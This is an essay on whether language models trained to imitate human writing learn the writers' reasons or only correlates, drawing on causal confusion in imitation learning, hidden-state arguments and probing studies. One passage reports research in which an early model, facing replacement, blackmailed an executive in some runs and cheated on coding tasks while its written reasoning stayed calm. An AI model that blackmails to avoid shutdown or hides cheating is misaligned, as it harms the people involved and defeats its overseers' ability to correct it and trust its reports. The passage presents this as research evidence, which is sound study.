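# Whether AI models trained to imitate human writing take over human reasons or only what goes along with them

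## What training on human writing rewards, and what it leaves open

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data, most of it human writing, and then adapt to many uses, from chatbots to programming assistants. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Much of what people write records a decision or carries one out, as when a doctor notes a prescription, a judge gives a ruling, or a customer cancels an order. A model that predicts such writing well has learned something that goes with the writers' decisions. It may have learned the writers' reasons, or it may have learned features that happened to accompany those reasons in the training data and that will mislead it when circumstances change. The difference matters to one proposal for building advanced AI safely, which is to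 have it imitate people.

### Next-token prediction as imitation

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens people actually wrote get high probability, and it does so by shrinking a quantity known as the loss:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{h} \log \pi\left(a^i_h \mid x^i, a^i_{1:h-1}\right)$$

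Here $\pi$ is the model, $i$ runs over the texts and $h$ over the positions in a text, $x^i$ is the opening context, and $a^i_h$ is the token that the writer put at position $h$. The writer's next word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.61 if the model gave it one chance in a hundred. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum to maximise, and note that maximising it means picking the model under which the observed texts are most probable.

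The formula for the loss doesn't include a writer's reasons for choosing a word. Two models that give the same words the same probabilities have the same loss, however they compute those probabilities.

Imitation learning means training a system to output what a demonstrator did in the same situation. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, collects pairs of situations and actions and fits a model to predict the action from the situation. Language modelling fits this description. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. Rohatgi and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) draws the same equivalence. Research on behavioural cloning in driving and game playing therefore bears on language models too.

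Rohatgi and colleagues restate a guarantee that comes with this equivalence. Suppose that one of the candidate models in the class $\Pi$ matches the human distribution of texts exactly. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, training on $n$ texts finds a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the human distribution is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With enough text, the imitator's output becomes statistically indistinguishable from the writers'. But the guarantee applies only when opening contexts come from the same distribution as those in the training data. It doesn't limit how far the imitator and the writers may differ on other contexts. And if no candidate matches the human distribution exactly, small errors can build up as the text gets longer.

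Developers rarely stop at pretraining. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which in some projects are records of people's choices. In reinforcement learning, they make high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not a human would have produced them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies what this adds to a model that has already learned to predict the next token.

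### What people mean by a reason

The word "reason" covers three things, which can differ for the same decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which counts in its favor and is therefore a justifying reason, or what philosophers call a normative reason. But some members of the government may own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and may back the tax because of that. The shares are then their operative reason, the consideration that caused their decision. The minister who presents the bill will presumably talk about children's health, so reducing obesity is also the stated reason, even though it didn't cause these members to back the tax. This need not involve lying, since people can misreport their own reasons in good faith.

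An operative reason may also justify nothing. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she is unfaithful. The encyclopedia separates what motivates Othello (the supposed infidelity) from what explains his act (the fact that he believes in it). This distinction makes little difference for an imitator, so "operative reason" can cover both, meaning the consideration as the person took it to be. Where the three kinds of reason show up in writing matters more. A stated reason is on the page, while an operative reason may leave no trace except the decision it produced.

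Asking whether a model takes over operative reasons assumes that those reasons are causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, reports that many philosophers denied this in the early 1960s and credits Donald Davidson with overturning the consensus. He did so in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing fancy) and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason and holds that it is the cause of the action.

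Davidson's main argument is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. A man may have exercised, wanted to lose weight, and thought exercise would help, but gone to the gym to see a friend. Something has to connect a reason to an action for the person to have acted because of it, and Davidson saw no satisfactory candidate other than causation. In another of his cases, a man poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Both motives fit the act, but the poisoner himself may be wrong about which one made him do it, and an imitator that learns from a record of the poisoning is no better placed to identify it.

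Davidson's opponents objected that causes require laws, and that no laws connect reasons with actions. He granted that nobody could sharpen generalisations about reasons and actions into laws that predict accurately, because what looks afterwards like *the* reason was, at the time, one consideration among many, and the outcome depended on how they weighed against each other. But he argued that reasons can still be causes, just as we can know that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows will break which windows. His point about weighing also implies that an imitator would need to capture how much each of a person's considerations counts, as well as what they are.

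Causalism became the dominant view, though it has always had critics. On one rival account, the intention that accompanies an act determines the reason for it, without having to cause the act. If Davidson is right, methods for telling causes from correlates apply directly to human reasons. The next piece of work can be applied in this way, although its own examples are cars and video games.

### The brake light

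*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical case in which two neural networks of the same kind learn to imitate a driver from the same recordings. Model A sees the windshield and the dashboard, while Model B sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings closely, but only B drives well on the road. The driver braked for pedestrians, but a dashboard light came on every time the driver braked, and A learned to brake when the light is on. When A is driving, the light comes on only if A brakes, so A has no signal to start braking.

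In general, the imitator receives at each moment $t$ a state $X^t$, made up of many variables, and the demonstrator's action $A^t$. Some of the variables influence the action. The others, called nuisance variables, do not, but they may still vary with it because the previous state and action influence everything in the present state. The previous state and action therefore act as a confounder, a variable that influences two others and makes them vary together. De Haan and colleagues use the term "causal misidentification" for cases where cloned policies "fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions", though the name that stuck is the one in the paper's title, causal confusion.

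The error stays invisible until the situations in use differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. Imitation causes such a shift even if the outside world stays the same, because in use the imitator chooses the actions instead of the demonstrator, and its choices change what it sees next.

To say what a robust imitator would have to learn, de Haan and colleagues borrow a distinction from the theory of causation, between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value from outside. Setting it is an intervention, written $do(x)$. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with an example from Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory. A farmer wants to know how the running time of a lawn sprinkler, $d$, affects the slipperiness of the pavement, $s$. The season $t$ influences both the sprinkler and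 the rain $r$. The two quantities the farmer might compute are:

$$p(s \mid d) = \sum_{t,r} p(t \mid d)\, p(r \mid t)\, p(s \mid d, r)$$

$$p(s \mid do(d)) = \sum_{t,r} p(t)\, p(r \mid t)\, p(s \mid d, r)$$

The two lines differ in one term. The upper line has $p(t \mid d)$ because someone who finds the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and hence about the rain. The lower line has $p(t)$ instead, because turning the sprinkler on gives no information about the season.

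The same distinction applies to the brake light as to the sprinkler. In the recordings, the probability that the driver is braking, given that the light is on, is close to 1. But if a mechanic reaches behind the dashboard and switches the light on, the probability of braking stays at its ordinary level. De Haan and colleagues argue that an imitator can withstand any shift in the state if it has learned $p(A \mid do(X))$, how the demonstrator would act if something outside set the state. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that only a model with the right list of causes can match this quantity for every state and action. Setting a variable from outside changes the demonstrator's action only if that variable is one of the action's causes, so two models that agree about all such changes must agree about which variables are causes. This assumes that the imitator can see everything the demonstrator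 acted on. If some of it is hidden, other errors arise, including self-delusion, in which an imitator treats its own output as evidence of facts that only the demonstrator could have known.

### What the tests found

De Haan and colleagues tested for the effect on five standard control tasks: MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained each imitator under two conditions, with the same network and demonstrations in both. In one condition, the input also included the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small digit on the screen. In the other, they left out the digit or, for MountainCar and Hopper, replaced the previous action with random noise. The extra information should not have made the imitators worse.

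All the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, which were recordings not used in training. When the imitators then took control, those that did not see the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to get there, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action had a lower error on held-out data than the one that did not, but scored lower in play. The demonstrators were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, so the result is not about human reasons. But because the experimenters had added the digit showing the previous action themselves, they knew it was not a cause of the demonstrators' actions.

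For a more realistic case, they reprint figures from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which trained a model to imitate a driver in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The driver was also a program, the game's own navigation system, and it supplied 2.5 million frames of driving. The imitator predicted one of nine actions (left, straight or right, each at fast, slow or stop). One version received the car's past positions and another did not. Wang and colleagues then tested each version in eight places that were not in the training data, and counted an intervention whenever the car got stuck and the game had to take over.

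| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out "perplexity" (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions (no unit given) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The "perplexity" that Wang and colleagues report is the average loss per action, the same logarithmic loss that language models train on. Assuming natural logarithms, the imitator with history typically gave the demonstrator's action a probability of about 43%, against 37% for the one without. The imitator with history predicted better but travelled little more than half as far before it needed rescue. The same thing happened when the researchers drew the overhead map with north at the top instead of the direction of travel.

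De Haan and colleagues call these figures strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings, which slightly overstates the case. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit the demonstrator's data, and they did not examine what their network was responding to. The collision counts also vary widely between runs. The driving figures show the kind of failure that causal misidentification would produce, but the evidence that it causes such failures comes from the control tasks, where the experimenters deliberately added the correlate.

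### Why more recordings do not help

Testing on held-out data is the usual way to check whether a model has learned something general. It fails here because the held-out data come from the same demonstrator, so the correlate still accompanies the cause. Model A and a model that brakes for pedestrians would behave differently in a scene where the light is on and the road is empty. The driver's recordings contain no such scene, and a thousand more hours of them would not add one.

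Held-out error can even favour the wrong rule. Suppose a driver brakes ten times in ten minutes, filmed at twelve frames a second. In all but twenty of the 7,200 frames, the driver's foot does what it did in the frame before. A rule that copies the previous action therefore makes twenty errors, while a rule that brakes for pedestrians but gets one frame in a hundred wrong makes 72. The copying rule has the lower error on any recording of this driver, though its errors fall on the only frames in which the driver decided anything. If it controlled a moving car, it would never brake, because it would keep repeating the previous action.

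Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from passive records, and de Haan and colleagues tried the idea behind one of them on MountainCar. The method tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. Before this adjustment, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Afterward, they carried 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. By this test, none of the three caused the action, and the nuisance variable scored slightly higher than the real causes. The method fails because the past determines the present state in such a task, so the present state adds no information once the past is known.

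An intervention can distinguish the two rules by creating the situation missing from the data. If someone switches the light on while the road is empty, the rules call for different actions, and the driver's behaviour shows which is right. De Haan and colleagues built a procedure on this idea. They trained one network to act under every hypothesis about which variables are causes ($2^n$ hypotheses for $n$ variables), then ran trials to choose among them. In one version, the demonstrator says what it would do in the states where the hypotheses imply the most different actions. In the other, the imitator acts on a hypothesis and receives only its total score for the episode. Using scores, a few tens of episodes closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper and identified the true causes. In Pong, the procedure identified the ball and the paddles as causes and excluded the printed digit.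 Asking the demonstrator was ineffective on the Atari games, and the approach works well only if the input is already separated into distinct factors.

In the driving example, an engineer can mask the dashboard, but this fix is hard to carry over to language. A language model's input consists of all the tokens so far, so when it generates text, that input always includes its own previous actions. Hiding them would not help, because it would remove a real cause along with the correlate. What a person has already written partly determines what that person writes next.

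### Two questions

Whether a model that learns to imitate human writing takes over the writers' operative reasons is a separate question from whether it would be safe if it did. A cloned driver that brakes for pedestrians has the human driver's reason and is safer for it, while one that responds to the brake light instead has missed the reason and is dangerous. But an imitator of Davidson's poisoner could also take over a human reason exactly, the wish to have Charles out of the way, and would then look for some other means if it had no poison. It would be lucky if this imitator had picked up only the poisoner's turn of phrase, since that would not lead it to harm Charles.

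## The case that a good enough imitator recovers the writer's reasons

A driving model trained to imitate a person can learn to brake whenever the brake indicator on the dashboard is lit. It predicts the person's braking well, but it has learned the wrong rule. People who expect language models to do better can attribute this mistake to the training recordings, which show one driver in one kind of car. Human writing is far more varied, and what people write next depends on what they believe and want. On this view, an imitator that keeps getting better at predicting human writing will eventually have to model the beliefs and wants themselves.

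### The argument from hidden states

The argument begins with where text comes from. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, assumes that a person with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and that the intention leads to an utterance $U$. A body of text is then the result of repeating three random draws:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

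Together, $B$ and $D$ closely resemble what Davidson calls a primary reason, which joins a belief to a pro attitude. A model that recovered both, and how they led to the intention, would have the writer's operative reason in Davidson's sense.

During training, a language model receives only $U$. But a writer's beliefs and desires usually affect more than one sentence, so earlier sentences carry information about them. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the model has few continuations to copy, and whether a continuation is plausible depends on what else such a person would think.

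Let $z$ stand for the writer's hidden state, including beliefs, goals and knowledge. The rules of probability then give:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{z} p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, z)\; p(z \mid \text{text})$$

The first factor is how likely the next word would be if the writer were in state $z$, and the second is how likely that state is, given the text so far. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that predicting from the past in this way gives the lowest expected logarithmic loss and amounts to Bayesian inference about the hidden variables when such variables govern the sequence. On this argument, a model close enough to the lowest possible loss must do something equivalent to working out who is writing and in what state of mind.

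Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both. Each article lists statements its author believes. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the sets are equally large and do not overlap. A model that ignores authorship gives a probability of 1/2 that the next statement comes from the first set. A model that tracks authorship also uses the earlier statements in the article. After one statement from the first set, the author is twice as likely to believe only that set as to believe both, so the probability that the next statement also comes from it is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6}$. After five such statements in a row, it is 65/66. If the sixth also comes from the first set, predicting which set it comes from adds 0.69 to the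 loss of the model that ignores authorship and 0.015 to the loss of the model that tracks it.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. A linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. If each token is one statement and the sets do not overlap, the expected accuracy of any method is at most 97.9%, because one in sixteen of the authors who believe both sets will open with five statements from the same set. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for one type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type.

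He does not conclude that the network has beliefs of its own, since its articles contradict one another. It can imitate any of the authors, given the right internal state. *Simulators*, an essay published online in 2022 under the pseudonym janus, similarly presents language models as systems that can produce many characters without being any of them. Shanahan and colleagues made a related case in 2023 using the idea of role play. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) summarises the idea by saying that the model simulates a weighted combination of all the agents consistent with the text so far. Those weights are the $p(z \mid \text{text})$ of the formula. So even if the argument succeeds, a pretrained model takes over the reasons of a great many people rather than one, and the context determines how much each person's reasons count.

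An older test shows how much context can matter. TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58% after one that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% after one full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions. The model evidently could already give some of the true answers, and did so more often when the prompt implied a writer who would give them.

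### Good predictors that missed the mechanism

The formula holds whatever $z$ stands for, whether the writer's motive or the weather on the day of writing. It constrains only the output probabilities, so a network may compute them without representing $z$ as a separate quantity. A perfect predictor has to distinguish only the states that lead to different text. A record that ends with the poisoning of Charles is equally probable under either of the motives that Davidson gives the poisoner. A longer record that described the poisoner's behavior at the funeral might be more probable under one of them. The imitator therefore has to recover a reason only to the extent that it shows in what people go on to write.

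Real models also fall short of the best possible predictor, and two papers by Keyon Vafa and colleagues examine what they can lack. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always produced legal turns, but the street map implied by their outputs contained streets that could not exist, and they performed worse when closed roads forced a detour. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a model on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, those forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

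Streets and gravity play the same role in these experiments as a writer's reasons do in text, because they generate the data without appearing in it. So the results count against inferring that a model has recovered the mechanism behind the data because it predicts the data accurately.

One reply is that the argument concerns a predictor at or near the lowest possible loss, and these models may not have been near it. But this makes the argument harder to apply, since nobody knows how low the loss on human writing could go, and a developer can't tell from a low loss whether a model is close enough. A better reply to the orbit experiment is that the task did not require forces. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately before Newton had a law to explain them, and a model rewarded only for predicting positions can do the same. A third reply, based on the taxi experiment, is that the imitator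 may need more varied data. Models that learned from random routes recovered the map better than models that learned from the shortest ones, presumably because random routes include turns that a sensible driver never takes.

### Why variety should help

Suppose the recordings of drivers come from many cars, some with a broken dashboard light. A rule of braking when the light comes on misses every stop in those cars, while a rule of braking for pedestrians works in all of them. The same should happen with writing. In one hospital's notes, a prescription for antibiotics may always follow a phrase from the hospital's form. Other hospitals use other forms, but doctors in all of them prescribe antibiotics for infections. A model trained on the notes of a thousand hospitals can lower its loss more easily by learning about infections than by learning a thousand forms.

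Writing has another advantage over a log of actions, because people write about what happened when they changed something. For example, a mechanic may post on a forum that he switched on the dashboard light in a parked car and it had no effect on the brakes. The driver's recordings contain nothing like this, but clinical trial reports and repair manuals contain many such statements. To predict them, a model needs some understanding of what happens when someone sets a variable rather than just observing it. People also write explanations of their decisions, but whether those explanations convey the reasons they acted on is a separate question.

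The argument from variety has two weak points. First, some correlates hold across nearly all writers, so more of their writing won't distinguish those correlates from the writers' reasons. Second, as the hidden-state argument suggests, a model may learn to recognise whose notes it is reading, and it could then use a separate shortcut for each hospital. That takes more capacity than one general rule, so training may well favour the general rule, but a model can reach low loss without it. A model with a thousand shortcuts would predict the notes of all thousand hospitals well but fail on those of a new hospital.

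### What robust behaviour requires

If a system does keep working in the new hospital, and in enough other changed conditions, there is a proof that it has learned causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision on the basis of what it observes and receives a score $U$. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program that outputs predictions. Its regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best achievable one, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy:

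$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

The environment then changes. Each change resets one or more variables by a rule that depends on no other variable, such as fixing a value or shifting it by a constant. The change may also be picked at random from several of this kind. The agent knows what the change is but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, the best decisions under all these changes determine the complete causal structure behind the score, including the probabilities. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ and which may leave out weak links. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

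The proof finds the points where the best decision changes. Suppose a doctor scores +1 for treating an infected patient, −1 for treating a healthy one, and 0 for not treating. On her new ward, a fraction $p$ of the patients have received a drug that suppresses the immune system. The rest have no infection, and she can't tell the two groups apart. If the drug leads to infection with probability $q$, treating everyone is better than treating no one when $pq > 1/2$. A doctor who starts treating once $p$ passes 0.625 is acting as if $q$ were 0.8. If her decisions are the best possible, then 0.8 is the true probability that giving the drug leads to infection, and anyone who watched her decisions could work it out.

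Predicting a writer fits this framework. The decision is the predicted word, the score is the accuracy of the prediction, and the writer's reasons are among the causes of the right answer. An imitator that still predicted the writer after every such change to the writer's circumstances and beliefs would have to contain a causal model of how those circumstances and beliefs lead to the words. But the theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the score. This holds for a model that only predicts, but not for one that converses with people, because its words affect what they write next. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such cases but have not proved it.

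Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the environment. Their agent observes everything, in a world with finitely many states whose rules stay fixed. It must achieve any goal made up of at most $n$ steps, with a success rate at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most:

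$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.75 for goals of two steps, which is useless, and about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. This is a reason for caution about imitation, because training scores each token against the one the writer wrote. The parallel is loose, though, because a writer's next word may be part of a long plan.

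The two theorems differ in how much causal knowledge they show an agent needs. An agent can succeed at every goal in an unchanging world without knowing which of two things that vary together at the same moment causes the other, but it has to know this to cope with changes to the world. Competence across many tasks is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned the right causes than competence after a change.

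A language model has no direct view of the writer, so results about fully observed worlds do not cover it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends them to agents that observe only part of the situation, and requires good performance only on average. He reduces prediction to bets on one of two outcomes. If one outcome has a probability of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}+\gamma$, and the agent loses a fraction $\delta$ of the best achievable success rate, it bets on the wrong outcome with a probability $w$ that satisfies:

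$$w \le \frac{\delta\,(1+2\gamma)}{4\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.02$, that is at most 3% of the time. An agent that bets this well across many tests must distinguish, in its memory, histories that call for different bets. Nayebi notes that his theorem does not show that an agent must distinguish states that the tests never separate, as in the poisoner's case.

He also proves that knowing exactly what each action would lead to does not, in general, settle what would have happened in one particular case if the action had been different. This limit bears on individual decisions because asking for the poisoner's operative reason comes close to asking whether he would have poisoned Charles if he had not wanted him out of the way.

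These theorems take an agent that already performs well and derive what it must contain, so they do not establish that training on human text produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt themselves note that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee that the agent learns one, and that if the training data fit more than one causal model, the agent can't know which is right. In that case the theorem counts against the imitator. In the brake light example, no learner could be sure of imitating the driver robustly from the recordings alone.

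### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for the hidden states directly in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models of 25 and 50 million parameters on the move lists of 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character and received no rules, picture of the board or information about the players.

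Karvonen then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the activations as input. On the larger model, the probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time. They also separated players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network with random weights reached 74.7% and 69.3%. Even random weights pass on some information from the moves, so training explains only the gap between the trained and untrained networks.

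A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a player's strength, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene inside the network by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to the model's activations while it played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. From the normal starting position, the larger model's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference cut it to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model won 16.7% of the time without help and 43.2% with the difference added. The hidden-state argument explains this well. Random moves look like the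 work of weak players, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, so a good imitator should go on to play weakly. Adding the difference changed the model's estimate of who was playing, and the model then played better chess than it had before.

The experiment supports the claim that predicting people leads a model to represent facts about them that are not in the text. But a player's strength is not a reason for a move. A strong player might give up a knight to expose the opponent's king, and Karvonen's probes do not show whether the model represents that purpose. His interventions also had side effects. When he removed one pawn from the model's internal board, the positions of the other pawns became less distinct.

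More recent work on a much larger model comes closer to motives. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They had it write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded its activations on the stories. To get a vector for each emotion, they took the average activation for that emotion and subtracted the average across all of them. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the paper, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain. When the researchers changed only the dose, the activation for "afraid" rose as the dose became life-threatening.

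To test whether the model uses its emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between 64 activities in pairs, and turned the choices into Elo scores. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). They then added a vector to the activations while the model processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions they tried, the size of this effect closely followed the original correlation between the vector and the scores (0.85), which suggests that the vectors influence the model's choices and don't just accompany them.

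Some of the effects resemble how a person might act under the same emotion. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it used blackmail in 22% of runs. Anthropic reports that adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding "calm" lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on how often the model cheated in programming tasks that had no honest solution. With "desperate" added, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed.

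This is the strongest evidence of its kind that a model's internal versions of human states influence its decisions, but it does not show that the model acts on human reasons. In Davidson's terms, desperation alone is not a reason, because a reason also needs a belief that the act would help. The vectors also differ from a person's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including other characters' emotions, and do not by themselves track one individual's state over time.

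Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also not purely an imitator, since Anthropic trained it further after pretraining to play an assistant. Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors come from pretraining, but that the later training changed when they activate, increasing "gloomy" and "reflective" and reducing "enthusiastic". If that is right, the model got these states from predicting human writing, but it no longer enters them on entirely the same occasions as the people who wrote the text.

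## The case that an imitator learns what accompanied the reasons

The argument from hidden states assumes that people's reasons leave enough of a trace in their writing for a good predictor to find them. The opposing case is that many reasons leave too little, and more writing of the same kind would not help. Some causes always occur with the same correlate in the data, so a predictor can't tell the two apart. Other causes are missing from the data altogether. These two gaps lead to different errors, and one invented example can show both.

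### The lender's archive

A lender writes letters to 1,000 loan applicants. It refuses the 500 with high debts and approves the rest. A clerk attaches a form to 490 of the refusals and 10 of the approvals. Debt is the lender's reason for refusing, and the form has no influence on the decision.

A rule of refusing whenever there is a form predicts 980 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, and a rule of refusing because of debt predicts all 1,000. The rules differ on only 20 letters, the 10 refusals without a form and the 10 approvals with one. In training, a model that uses no information about the applicants has an average loss of 0.69 per decision. A model that uses only the form, and gives refusal a probability of 98% with it and 2% without, has an average loss of about 0.10, so the form alone provides about 86% of the possible improvement. The decision may be one word in a letter of several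 hundred, so the remaining improvement is a tiny part of the total loss.

More letters would help somewhat. An archive of 100,000 would contain 2,000 letters that contradict the form rule, and a large enough model would probably fit them eventually. But if the clerk attached the form to every refusal and to no approval, both rules would predict every letter correctly, however many the lender wrote. The model would then learn whichever rule is easier for it to learn, and a form is easier to spot than a debt problem spread over several pages.

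Suppose a new regulation then requires the form in every file. The debt rule still works, but the form rule now refuses everyone. If half of the next 1,000 applicants have low debts, the form rule wrongly refuses those 500. A driving model trained by imitation makes the same mistake when it brakes in response to the dashboard light.

In another version of this example, the lender looks up debts in a separate register, and the archive contains only the applications and the replies, with no record of the debts or the form. A model trained on this archive can't tell whom to refuse. It reaches its lowest possible loss by giving refusal a probability of one half, so when it writes the letters itself, it refuses half the applicants at random. It then writes that their debts are too high, because every refusal in the archive gives that reason. Of 1,000 new applicants, about 250 with low debts receive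 a refusal that gives a false reason, and about 250 with high debts receive a loan.

This model connects refusals with debt, as the lender did, so it has not mistaken a correlate for the cause. It has the lender's reason but lacks the fact about the applicant that the reason depends on. Research on imitation learning makes the same distinction. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "causal delusion" for errors caused by a hidden confounder, and contrasts this with work on causal confusion, such as that of de Haan and colleagues, which assumes that the imitator can observe the confounder somewhere in its input.

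### Why the model's own refusal misleads it

Ortega and colleagues gave the standard analysis of the second error, which they call self-delusion. Let $\theta$ be the fact that only the demonstrator knew, $a$ the action, and $o$ whatever the imitator observes afterwards. There are two ways to work out $\theta$ from the other two, where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities of all possible $\theta$ add up to 1:

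$$p(\theta \mid a, o) \propto p(o \mid \theta, a)\; p(a \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)$$

$$p(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto p(o \mid \theta, a)\; p(\theta)$$

The upper line is right for someone who watches the lender. It contains the factor $p(a \mid \theta)$, the probability of a refusal given the applicant's debts, because the lender knew the debts and its refusal is evidence about them. When a model produces the refusal itself, without access to the debts, the refusal is no evidence about them, so the factor drops out and the lower line is right. But a model that simply predicts the next word treats its own words and the lender's the same way, so it follows the upper line in both cases.

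Suppose a refused applicant writes back that she has no debts, and that 80% of refused applicants with low debts would do so, against 20% of those with high debts. The probability that her debts are low rises from 50% to 80% by the lower line. It stays at zero by the upper line, whatever she writes, because the lender never refused anyone with low debts. The model would therefore keep writing that she owes too much. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with a similar imagined conversation, in which a fast-food assistant keeps going back to cheeseburgers although the customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos.

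Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer interaction. One of five slot machines paid out with a probability of 0.75 and the others with 0.25. An expert knew which was best and played it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that didn't know the best machine then played 20 rounds. In three runs, the imitator treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them. It found the best machine in one run. In another, it played the same poor machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. In three further runs, it treated its choices as interventions, and each time it played the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

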